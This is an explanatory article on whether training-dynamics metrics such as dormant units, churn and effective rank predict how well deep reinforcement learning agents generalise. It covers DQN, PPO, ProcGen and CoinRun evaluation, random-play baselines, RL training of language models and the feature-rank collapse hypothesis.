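# Do training metrics predict how well deep reinforcement learning agents generalise?

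## How agents learn and what is logged while they train

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players of Go and the video game Dota, and engineers use the method to control robots.

Deep reinforcement learning agents usually need a lot of tuning to perform well, and an agent that masters its training tasks may do badly on tasks that differ only slightly. Researchers therefore record measurements from inside the network during training, such as how many of its units have become inactive, how large its updates are, and how often an update changes the action the agent would choose. A training-dynamics metric is any such measurement that can be computed from the network or its updates without running the agent on unseen tasks. People often read these metrics as signs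 of how well the agent will cope with unfamiliar situations. Whether this is justified depends partly on how agents learn and partly on what "predict" means.

A simple example is a corridor of four squares, A to D, with a coin on D. The learning program, called the agent, starts on A. The square it stands on is the *state*, and its *actions* are to move left or right. Reaching D brings a *reward* of 1 and ends the episode; every other move brings 0. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the *return* is the total reward of an episode. Most methods discount the return, shrinking a reward by a factor γ for every step the agent has to wait for it. With γ at 0.9, the policy "always go right" collects 0, 0 and 1, so its discounted return from A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. No policy does better in this corridor. In a mirrored corridor, with the start on D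 and the coin on A, the same policy has a return of 0. People hope that training metrics will reveal in advance when an agent will get a high return on the levels it trained on but a low one on levels it has never played.

### Learning values: DQN

One route to a good policy is to learn how much each action is worth. The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. In the corridor, moving right is worth 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A, and an agent with these numbers only has to pick the highest. Q-learning finds them without a map of the corridor. After each move it shifts the estimate for that move towards a target:

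target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value in the next state)

Suppose all the estimates start at 0. When the agent first steps from B to C, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so it learns nothing. Later it finds the coin by chance, and the estimate for moving right from C climbs to 1. The target for the same step from B to C is now 0.9, because the agent's estimates have changed, although the corridor has not. Training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called *bootstrapping*, and the difference between the target and the estimate being trained is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error. Bootstrapping also passes on mistakes, so if the estimate for C overshoots to 1.5, the target for B becomes 1.35. Because the formula always takes the highest estimate, it favours overestimates.

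A table of values works for four squares but not for a video game, which has too many possible screens to list. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last four frames of the screen as input and outputs one value for each available action. With nearly identical settings on seven Atari games, DQN beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. Each update adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared TD error.

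DQN stores its moves in a *replay buffer*, here the latest million frames, and each update learns from 32 of them. It draws these at random rather than in order because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Later versions add a *target network*, an older copy of the weights that computes the targets. This copy changes only at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between changes.

How often an agent reuses stored data is a separate setting. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, define the *replay ratio* as the number of gradient updates per step of play. DQN's is 0.25, or one update every four steps, so the oldest data in a buffer of a million steps comes from a policy 250,000 updates old. Fedus and colleagues varied the size of the buffer and the age of its oldest data while holding the number of updates fixed. Across 14 Atari games,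 the median change in the score of Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, ranged from −78% to +29% relative to its default. A smaller change can also matter. The agent in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) scored better at a ratio of 1/8 than at 1/4, although the older Double DQN gained nothing from the lower ratio. Settings that affect return this much probably also affect the network's internals, which makes it harder to compare a metric across runs with different settings.

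### Learning a policy directly: PPO

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy itself. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of the others. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a widely used one, PPO, which works in rounds. Several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps with the current policy. A learned value function predicts the return from each state, and the *advantage* of an action is how much better things went than that prediction. The algorithm then makes several passes over the fresh data in small batches, maximising for each action

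min( r × advantage, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds r between the two limits, 0.8 and 1.2 when ε is 0.2. If the policy went right from C with probability 0.5 and this paid off, the objective rewards raising that probability to 0.6 and gives nothing for going further. Without such a limit, repeated passes over the same data often wreck the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all. After each round the algorithm discards its data and plays again. PPO bootstraps too, since the value predictions enter the advantages.

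Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort training regimes by where the data come from. PPO learns from data its current policy has just collected, while DQN learns from a buffer that also holds data from older policies. Both are online in the broad sense that the agent keeps acting while it learns. In *offline* training, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that another policy collected, and it does not play the game until training is over. This is appealing in medicine or driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Offline training also suits the study of metrics because every run can use exactly the same data.

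### Why the data and the targets keep shifting

A network that learns to classify photographs trains on a fixed set of pictures and labels. In reinforcement learning, three things change during training even when the game stays the same, as *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) points out. The states change because a random policy in the corridor stays around A and B, and C turns up often only once the agent has improved. The true values change because the return from A depends on how well the agent plays from there. The bootstrapped targets also change, even under a fixed policy, as in the step from B to C. Training on an offline dataset stops the states from changing, but the targets still change.

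These shifts can reinforce each other. Mnih and colleagues describe an agent whose best action is to move left, so most of its data come from the left-hand side. If the best action changes to moving right, most of its data will then come from the right. This feedback can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution or make them diverge.

Igl and colleagues suspected that the shifting has lasting effects on the network. They first trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 2,500 passes. For the first 1,000 they used too few pictures, wrong labels or noisy labels, then the full, correct set for the remaining 1,500. Final accuracy on the training pictures barely fell, but accuracy on test pictures was clearly lower and did not recover. They then trained game-playing agents with PPO and periodically taught a freshly initialised network to imitate the current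 one. On Climber, a game with separate training and test levels, this raised return on the test levels but not on the training levels. Neither experiment isolates which kind of shift causes the harm, but they show that two networks can perform alike on training data and differently on other data, which is a good reason to examine their internals.

A related worry is *plasticity loss*, a network's declining ability to fit new data as training goes on. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the error a long-trained network ends up with on a new task, minus the error of a freshly initialised network after training on the same task. Measuring this directly requires extra training at every check. Counting silent units takes far less computation, and the count has become a "common proxy for plasticity" (*Load Balancing Neurons*,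 2026).

The usual measures of progress are also unreliable. Return is noisy, because a small change in the weights can send the agent into quite different parts of a game. Mnih and colleagues worked around this by collecting a fixed set of states before training and tracking the network's highest predicted value for each state, averaged over the set. This early training-dynamics metric rose much more smoothly than the return, but a network that increasingly overestimates its values would also produce a smooth upward curve. The loss in policy-gradient training is even less reliable, since it can fall without limit while the policy collapses, and OpenAI's teaching text *Extra Material* advises caring only about average return.

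Today's logs are much fuller. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), a study of agents that train for 400 million steps, plots two kinds of impaired unit along with the sizes of gradients and weights. The metrics in use fall into a handful of families:

- Effective rank and its relatives measure how many independent directions the outputs of the last hidden layer, the agent's *features*, spread over.
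- Counts of dormant, dead or saturated units measure how much of the network has stopped responding usefully to its input.
- Churn measures how far an update changes the network's outputs for states outside its batch, including the share of states whose preferred action flips.
- Interference compares the gradients for two inputs, to find out whether learning on one helps or harms the other.
- Gradient norm and parameter norm are the overall sizes of the gradients and of the weights.
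- Curvature, or sharpness, measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes around the current weights.
- Held-out predictors, such as the TD error on stored steps that the researchers kept out of training, measure how well the network fits data it did not learn from.

### Correlation in three versions

To test whether a metric correlates with performance, researchers usually train many agents, record one value of the metric and one of the return for each, and compute a correlation coefficient. The three common coefficients all range from −1 to 1. For example, three invented runs might have effective ranks of 20, 40 and 90 and average returns on unseen levels of 2, 5 and 4.

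Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It multiplies each run's difference from the average metric by its difference from the average return, adds up the products, and rescales the sum. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value out of numerical data* gives the example of one set of temperatures in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, which correlate perfectly. For the three runs, Pearson's coefficient is 0.45. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's after replacing each number with its rank, so it measures only whether one quantity tends to rise with the other, along a line or a curve. For the same runs, it is 0.5.

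Kendall's coefficient, τ, looks at pairs of runs. A pair is concordant if the run with the higher metric also has the higher return, and discordant if it has the lower one. With n runs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Two of the three pairs here are concordant. The runs with ranks 40 and 90 are discordant, because the return falls from 5 to 4. This gives τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* explains that a τ of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. If the third run had a rank of 400 instead of 90, Pearson's coefficient would drop to 0.23, but the other two coefficients would not change. For this reason, *Kendallknight*, a paper on software for computing τ, recommends τ for data with outliers. When runs tie, for example because several have no dead units, a correction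 changes the denominator.

Three runs are too few to establish a correlation, because τ would be 0.33 or higher half the time even if the returns fell in random order. For a metric whose high values are supposed to be bad, such as the share of dormant units, a negative correlation is the encouraging result. A correlation over successive moments of one run is weaker evidence than a correlation over separate runs. Almost everything drifts with time within a run, so any metric that rises steadily will correlate with a return that rises steadily. Even across runs, a setting that affects both the metric and the return can produce a correlation. A refined version of τ addresses this by comparing only runs that differ in one setting.

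### Association, forecast and cause

The statement that a metric "predicts" performance can mean three different things, and each can concern return on the training task, return on unseen levels, or the difference between the two.

An association between a metric and performance means that the two vary together in the runs studied. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, for example, the share of dormant units rose steadily in agents trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, then faster after 200 to 300 million steps, just when their return fell. This association is with return during training, so it doesn't show whether dormant units predict performance on unseen levels.

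To test whether a training metric forecasts which agent will do better, researchers choose a rule using old runs, such as "prefer the agent with fewer dormant units", then apply it to new runs and count how often it picks the better agent. A metric can pass this test without causing the difference between agents. For example, if too high a learning rate both makes units dormant and ruins the policy, dormant units will forecast failure as long as the learning rate is what differs between runs, but may stop doing so when the runs differ in network size instead. A reliable forecast would still help researchers stop bad runs early or choose among finished ones.

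To design better algorithms, researchers need to know whether changing a metric changes performance. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormant units cause plasticity loss or are only a symptom of it. Experiments that intervene on a metric are hard to interpret because they rarely change only one thing. Partly resetting a network's weights reduces dead units, but it also limits weight growth, counters vanishing gradients and may make the agent explore more, so a higher return after a reset does not show which of these effects was responsible.

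Cases where a metric changes but performance does not follow are more informative. *PRIME* (2026) tested two variants of a reset method on teams of drones that provide emergency communications. Both kept the share of dormant units at roughly 10–18%, against 40–45% without resets, but one still had an abrupt drop in return. Klein and colleagues describe a similar case for sharpness, from a test by Lee and colleagues on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. An optimiser that seeks out flat regions of the loss greatly reduced sharpness, but plain resets earned more reward despite leaving the network with a much sharper loss.

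## What counts as generalisation

The reward in that comparison came from the same 26 Atari games the agents had trained on. A high score shows that an agent has learned those games, but not how it would do on anything else. To measure generalisation, researchers have to test agents on tasks the agents have never practised and choose a metric for the results. The two most common metrics can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

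### Training return, test return and the gap

Many games can generate their own levels. A seed, which is just a number, fixes the layout of each level, while the rules stay the same throughout. Researchers let the agent practise on some levels, the *training levels*, and keep others back as *test levels*. The agent then plays the test levels without learning from them, a setup known as zero-shot. The standard definitions, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, are short:

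training return = average return over the training levels

test return = average return over the test levels

generalisation gap = training return − test return

An agent can therefore raise its test return by doing better in training, by losing less on the way to new levels, or both.

Suppose agent A averages 10 on its training levels and 6 on the test levels, and agent B averages 5 and 4. The gap between training and test scores is 4 for A and only 1 for B, but A scores higher on both sets of levels and is the better choice for new ones. B's gap is small because B learned little in training, so its score had little room to fall. Agent C, which presses buttons at random, averages 1 on both sets and has no gap.

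Now add a training metric, again with invented numbers:

| Agent | Dormant units | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 40% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Kendall's τ between the share of dormant units and the test return is −1, so dormant units look harmful. Kendall's τ between that share and the gap is also −1, so a researcher who looked only at the gap, where smaller counts as better, might conclude that dormant units help agents generalise. But the metric detects failed training, and failed training produces a small gap.

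Real agents can behave like A and B. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents with two different image-processing networks on BigFish, a game in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. Agents with the standard network had an average return of 2.10 on training levels and 1.22 on test levels, while agents with the alternative averaged 6.70 and 4.42. The standard network's gap was much smaller (0.88 against 2.29), but its test return was about a quarter of the alternative's.

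The generalisation gap is still useful. Kirk and colleagues point out that benchmark games rarely resemble the tasks people eventually care about, so a user may prefer an agent with a lower score and a small gap, because its training performance better predicts its later performance. They also suggest using the gap to break ties between agents with similar test returns, but recommend it only as a supplement to test return. If two agents have the same training return, the gap and the test return must rank them the same way. The two rankings can disagree when training returns differ, as they nearly always do in a sweep over learning rates or network sizes.

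### CoinRun and ProcGen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts on the far left and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin on the far right. The coin gives a fixed reward and is the only source of reward, so the average score amounts to the percentage of levels solved. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited supply, and tested them all on unseen levels from the same generator.

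With a small network, agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and 67% of unseen ones, while agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 89% of those levels and 88% of unseen ones. As the number of training levels grew, training return mostly fell and test return rose at every step, so ranking these agents by training return would nearly reverse their order by test return. A larger network, IMPALA, also solved only 67% of unseen levels after training on 100, but it solved 98% of both sets after training on 16,000. With too few levels, agents memorise, and a larger network does little to help. The number of training levels affects test return so strongly that a comparison of metrics across runs has to hold it fixed.

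ProcGen extends the idea to 16 games, including CoinRun. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, recommend training on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, or on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, and then testing on all the levels the generator can produce, of which the training levels are a negligible part. Some researchers separate the two sets completely. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses levels 0 to 199 for training and levels from 200 onwards for testing.

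Rewards differ from game to game, so Cobbe and colleagues rescale them:

normalised return = (return − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum is the score of an agent that trained without seeing the screen, and the maximum is roughly the best achievable score. They found strong overfitting to small sets of training levels in almost all games, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. As with agent B, the gap in some games is relatively small, they write, "only because both training and test performance are poor".

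A study that uses ProcGen does not necessarily measure generalisation. The benchmark also has a track for learning speed, in which agents train and test on the full range of levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains on 200 fixed levels per game and reports final returns on those same levels. Hard-mode settings also vary. For example, *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps. The "ProcGen score" that a metric correlates with can therefore be any of several quantities.

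A good training metric would be most useful when two agents have similar training returns but generalise differently, as in the *Impoola* experiments. Trumpp and colleagues changed one layer of the IMPALA network so that it averages each feature map into a single number. In easy mode, the standard network scored only a little lower than the new one on the training levels, but clearly lower on the unseen ones. A metric that clearly separated the two networks during training would add information to the training return that researchers already log. A strong correlation with test return across a sweep that includes failed runs doesn't show that a metric adds information, because a metric that merely follows training return can also correlate well there.

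### Other things people call generalisation

Many results about training metrics come from Atari games, where the agent trains and tests on the same game. The generalisation gap is then zero by definition, and a metric that "predicts performance" predicts how well the agent learned its training task. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues showed how misleading this setup can be by imitating it in ProcGen. Every episode followed the same sequence of levels, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers randomised the order of levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

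Robustness to altered inputs differs from success on ProcGen's test levels. Those levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so everything in them could have appeared in training, whereas altered inputs have colours, camera angles or rules that the agent could never have met. The mirrored corridor, where "always go right" earned nothing, poses the same problem. CoinRun's test levels cannot expose this failure because the coin is at the right-hand end in every training and test level, so even a perfect test return doesn't show whether the agent looks for the coin or just runs right.

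Atari agents take shortcuts of this kind. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, edited the memory of running Atari games to create variations, most of them easier than the original. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from the paddle. One variation makes the opponent stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game no harder, but an agent that relies on the paddle can no longer tell where the ball is. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested scored markedly lower on the variations. Agents that work with a list of objects instead of raw pixels had the smallest overall drop, 20%. Human players, after a short practice on the original game, kept up their scores on many of the variations. The agents' scores on the training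 game were a poor guide to their performance on the variations, and there is no particular reason to expect a metric that predicts those scores to do better.

Researchers usually test an agent trained offline, on a fixed dataset, in the same game that produced the data. They let it play and record its *online return*. This tests a kind of generalisation, because the agent's own choices lead it to situations that the dataset covers thinly or not at all. But the levels and rules may be exactly the ones in the data. Experiments on the rank of learned features often use this setup. A study can also combine generalisation beyond the dataset with generalisation across environments. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an agent that learns from datasets collected in several environments and defines its generalisation gap over environments, as Kirk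 and colleagues do for levels.

Plasticity loss concerns what a network could learn with more training, while test return measures how well the agent plays now. A freshly initialised network has no plasticity loss by Klein and colleagues' definition, yet it plays about as well as chance on every level. An agent whose network can no longer learn anything may still play new levels well. The two may be connected, since Trumpp and colleagues suggest that overfitting may go along with plasticity loss, and Juliani and Ash found that PPO agents lose plasticity on ProcGen. Even so, evidence that a metric tracks plasticity doesn't show that it tracks test return.

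### What a test return is worth

Even a test return on unseen levels can mislead if we don't know what a random policy would score. Keshari's agents each trained with PPO for 8 million steps on 200 levels of one of eight ProcGen games, with six runs per game, three for each of two image-processing networks. Keshari then tested each agent for 384 episodes on unseen levels and measured a *random floor* on the same levels, which is the return of a policy that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability.

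When testing a PPO policy, one can draw actions at random according to the policy's probabilities ("sampling") or always take the most probable action. The table shows the average return on unseen levels for each method, with games ordered by policy entropy.

| Game | Entropy | Random floor | Sampling | Most probable action | Sampling clearly above floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.79 | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | yes |
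| BigFish | 1.97 | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | uncertain |
| FruitBot | 2.08 | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | yes |
| Miner | 2.09 | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | yes |
| CoinRun | 2.26 | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | yes |
| BossFight | 2.33 | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | uncertain |
| Dodgeball | 2.43 | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | yes |
| Heist | 2.57 | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | no |

In Miner, the most striking case, the agent scores five times the random floor on unseen levels when it samples its actions. When the same network always takes its most probable action, it scores about half the floor, and it did so in all six runs. This is probably because an agent with only a slight preference for an action can get stuck repeating it, while a little randomness would eventually free it. Keshari also tested another explanation, that the most probable action loses out when several buttons do the same thing and split the probability between them.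 Adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons did not fix the low scores, which fits the first explanation but does not prove it. There is no simple correction, because in FruitBot taking the most probable action did better than sampling in every run.

In Miner, the agent's preferred action is a very poor guide to how it plays when its actions are sampled. This could matter for any metric that concerns the preferred action, such as policy churn.

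In Heist, where the player must collect keys to reach a gem, the sampled agent scored 2.88 against a random-play floor of 3.15. The game pays 10 or nothing, so the agent solved about 29% of unseen levels and random play about 32%. The difference was well within the noise, and Keshari could not distinguish the trained agent from chance. Longer training did not help on the unseen levels. After 25 million steps, return on the training levels had climbed to 6.94, against a floor of 3.54 there, while return on unseen levels was 3.00. A metric that followed progress on Heist's training levels would therefore have looked excellent without predicting performance on new ones. Comparing gaps would not have helped much either, because the standard network had a significantly larger gap than the alternative at 25 million steps, but both played unseen levels at about the level of chance.

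The generalisation gap also depends on how agents choose actions. In Heist at 8 million steps, the gap was 1.54 when agents sampled their actions and 0.71 when they always took the most probable one, but in the second case they scored worse than chance on both training and test levels.

Policy entropy is itself a common training metric. It measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

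entropy = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Policy entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and ln 15, or 2.71, if it gives all 15 actions equal probability. People often read high entropy late in training as a sign that the agent has not converged. Keshari's chosen cut-offs of 2.0 and 2.3 flagged six of the eight games, but in four of those six the agents were clearly better than random play. BossFight was inconclusive, and only in Heist did the agents look no better than chance. The cut-offs did not flag BigFish, although its agents were not clearly better than random play.

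The problem is partly that many of ProcGen's 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three actions move the player left, and a policy that chooses equally among them has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, even though it always moves left. Keshari found that such duplicate actions accounted for between 32% and 66% of each game's entropy. Once equivalent actions were counted as one, only two or three games still exceeded the cut-offs, depending on how the actions were grouped. PPO's objective also usually includes an entropy bonus, so some of the entropy is deliberate, and Cobbe and colleagues found that a larger bonus improved test return in CoinRun. High entropy is a reason to compare an agent with random play, but on its own it is weak evidence of failure. Since the comparison here is between eight different games, it also can't show whether entropy would separate good agents from bad ones within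 a single game.

Keshari also read the evaluation code behind twelve published ProcGen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested agents on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents. In nine, the evaluation code inherited this choice instead of setting it explicitly. Six reported test returns as running averages during training, which mix the scores of several successive versions of the agent. These practices don't make the published numbers wrong, and Keshari doesn't claim they do, but test returns from different projects may not measure quite the same thing, which complicates pooling them.

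Keshari's agents were weak, which limits how widely the results apply. They trained for about a third of the usual 25 million steps, with fewer parallel copies of the game than usual, and their normalised score on unseen levels averaged 0.19. Stronger agents tend to have more decisive policies, for which the two action rules should agree more often, as they did in StarPilot. Six runs per game are also too few to settle moderate differences, so the results for BigFish and BossFight are uncertain. Beating random play is a low standard, since Dodgeball's agents met it but did no better on the normalised scale than an agent that cannot see the screen. The Heist finding seems more reliable because it persisted at 25 million steps.

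### When the gap disappears: language models

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning too. The model writes a solution to a problem, a program checks the final answer, and a correct answer earns the reward. The average return is then the share of problems the model solves.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and another copy on the test questions. On the test questions, the first copy scored 74.04% and the second 74.00%, compared with 68.80% for the model before this training. The gap between the copies was also less than half a percentage point on grade-school maths and medical exam questions. By contrast, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers,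 practising on the test questions raised the MATH score from 42% to 64%.

This comparison uses only scores on the test questions, so it does not measure the generalisation gap, which also depends on the return on the training questions. It shows that a model trained by reinforcement learning got no benefit from having seen the test, either because this kind of training leads to little memorising or because the training and test questions are so alike that practising on either set works equally well.

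A third possibility is that the model had already been trained on the test questions before reinforcement learning began. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the same family, could complete more than half of the problems in a 500-question MATH test set word for word when given the first 60% of each. Chen and colleagues argue against leakage on the grounds that training clearly improved the models, but that argument is weak because a model can partly memorise a question and still get better at answering it. Their results for Llama-3-8B, from a different developer, are more persuasive. It scored 43.75% on MATH after training on the training questions and 43.82% after training on the test questions.

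The ordinary gap, training return minus test return, can still open up if training continues long enough. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Success on the training problems and on held-out problems rose together for five passes. After that, training success climbed from 69% to 77%, widening the gap by about eight points, while held-out accuracy stayed at about 72%. Test performance can also improve after training performance has levelled off. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), models that practised on a single problem mastered it within 100 steps, and their accuracy on test problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps afterwards. In *GrammarRL* (2026), which trained a much smaller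 model, training and test performance stayed close throughout.

If the gap hardly varies between runs, a metric has little except noise to correlate with. Researchers can still try to predict test accuracy itself, including when it stops improving, and performance on problems unlike the training ones, where runs do differ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of the 7B model on each. Averaged over all five levels, the copies scored almost the same, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the copy trained on them scored 64%, while the copy trained on the easiest scored 52%.

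They also trained a model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five groups of problems increasingly distant from them in meaning. It beat the untrained model by 7.25 points on the nearest group but did 2.5 points worse than it on the farthest. Each group had only 80 problems, so that loss amounts to two questions, but the steady decline across the five groups, which also appeared with a smaller model, is less likely to be chance. When the problems came with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. The published comparison covers only models trained with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it whether that training caused the weakness.

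*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tests generalisation with puzzles about functions that transform strings of text. The test puzzles use functions absent from training, with longer strings and more solutions to find, and changing the model's reasoning strategies significantly improved its performance on them. For such models, whether a metric predicts generalisation can depend on which test return a researcher wants to forecast. In the experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the share of hard problems solved at the first attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A metric that predicted this fall would have seemed wrong to a researcher who measured only first-attempt success.

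## Rank of the learned features

Much of the evidence on training metrics for game-playing agents concerns the rank of the learned features. In early experiments, agents whose feature rank fell also played worse, but in a later, larger set of experiments, many agents did not fit this pattern. Nearly all of these experiments measured return on the game the agent had trained on, so they are only indirect evidence of how well agents play unseen levels.

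### Effective rank

The features are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. The final layer computes each action value as a weighted sum of these features, so two states with nearly identical features get nearly identical values. To see how well the features separate states, researchers feed a batch of states through the network and record the features in a matrix, with one row per state and one column per unit. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the independent directions in which the rows extend and the size of each, its singular value σ, ordered from largest to smallest.

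Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, condense that list into one number:

effective rank = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here d is the number of units and δ is a small threshold, set to 0.01. Suppose a layer of four units has singular values 80, 15, 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to 100. With δ = 0.01, the effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99. The largest two add up to 95 and the largest three to 99.5, so the effective rank is 3. With δ = 0.1, the sum only has to reach 90, so the effective rank is 2. The effective rank also cannot exceed the number of states in the batch. Ranks from studies with different thresholds or batch sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

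### Effective dimension

Effective dimension sounds similar but measures something else. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

effective dimension = S × maxᵢ ‖P eᵢ‖²

where S is the number of states in the environment and eᵢ is the function that equals 1 in state i and 0 everywhere else. P projects that function onto the set of functions that the final layer can build from the features. The squared length ‖P eᵢ‖² lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when the network can change its value for state i without changing its value for any other state.

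In the corridor with squares A to D, a single feature that equals 1 on every square has rank 1 and effective dimension 1, because whatever the network learns about one square applies to all of them. A single feature that equals 1 on D and 0 elsewhere also has rank 1, but its effective dimension is 4, the maximum, because the network learns nothing about D from visits to A, B and C.

Le Lan and colleagues proved a bound on the error of values learned from the returns of n randomly chosen states, with the features held fixed. Part of the error comes from the features' inability to express the true values, and adding features reduces it. The rest comes from limited data and grows with the effective dimension. The theorem covers generalisation to unvisited states of the same environment, which is easier than generalisation to new levels.

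They illustrated the bound with two invented environments of 400 states each, a 20 × 20 grid and a torus (the same grid with opposite edges joined). In each, they built k features from the pattern of future visits to each state, so the rank was k in both. The effective dimension stayed close to k on the torus but rose well above it on the grid. When they estimated values from 300 sampled states, the torus features generalised clearly better, a difference that rank could not have predicted.

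### The collapse hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues noticed that the effective rank of value networks dropped steeply after an initial period of learning, and that return often dropped with it. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Gradient descent tends to produce features with a few large directions and many negligible ones.
2. Bootstrapping repeats the process. Each round of training fits targets that the previous network produced, so the losses of rank accumulate.
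3. A network whose features cover few directions confuses many states with one another, so it cannot fit later targets.
4. A network that cannot fit its targets plays badly.

The support for gradient descent's tendency is partly mathematical. In a network made only of linear layers, Kumar and colleagues show that large singular values grow exponentially faster than small ones, so the effective rank falls as the updates within a round go on. For the accumulation over rounds they derive a bound:

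rank after k rounds ≤ starting rank + total gains − total of (fitting error / λ)

Gains in rank come from rewards and from movement between states, which can make the new targets more complicated than the old estimates. The constant λ sets the strength of the pull towards low rank. Once the targets nearly equal the network's previous estimates, the gains vanish and the rank can only fall, so on this account the risk of losing rank is greatest when learning is almost complete. The derivation is a guide to how real agents behave, but not a proof, because it covers only linear networks. Kumar and colleagues also used an explicit penalty on rank in place of gradient descent's pull towards low rank, because nobody knows the exact form of that pull.

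Their experiments are stronger evidence that bootstrapping is involved. The features of offline DQN agents on Atari ended training with an effective rank of only 20 to 100, out of a possible 512, and four times as much data did not prevent this. The researchers also tested a gridworld, a small maze-like environment. There, the rank still collapsed when they restarted the network from scratch before every round, so a poor state inherited from earlier training was not the cause. It also collapsed when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy. It did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns the agent had collected (Monte Carlo targets).

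One test of whether low rank hampers fitting used the gridworld again, because its optimal values can be computed exactly. As the rank fell, the best weighted sum of the features matched those values steadily less well. In the Atari game Seaquest, the TD error rose as the rank fell.

The link between rank and return is the weakest step. The two fell together during training, both offline and in online training with a high replay ratio, but a correlation over time within a run is weak evidence of a causal link. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to raise the rank directly by adding a penalty equal to the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. On 16 Atari games, with 5% of the recorded data, the penalty improved offline DQN on every game, by a median of 74.5%. It improved CQL, a method designed for offline data, on 11 games, by a median of 14.1%. In online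 training, the penalty raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%.

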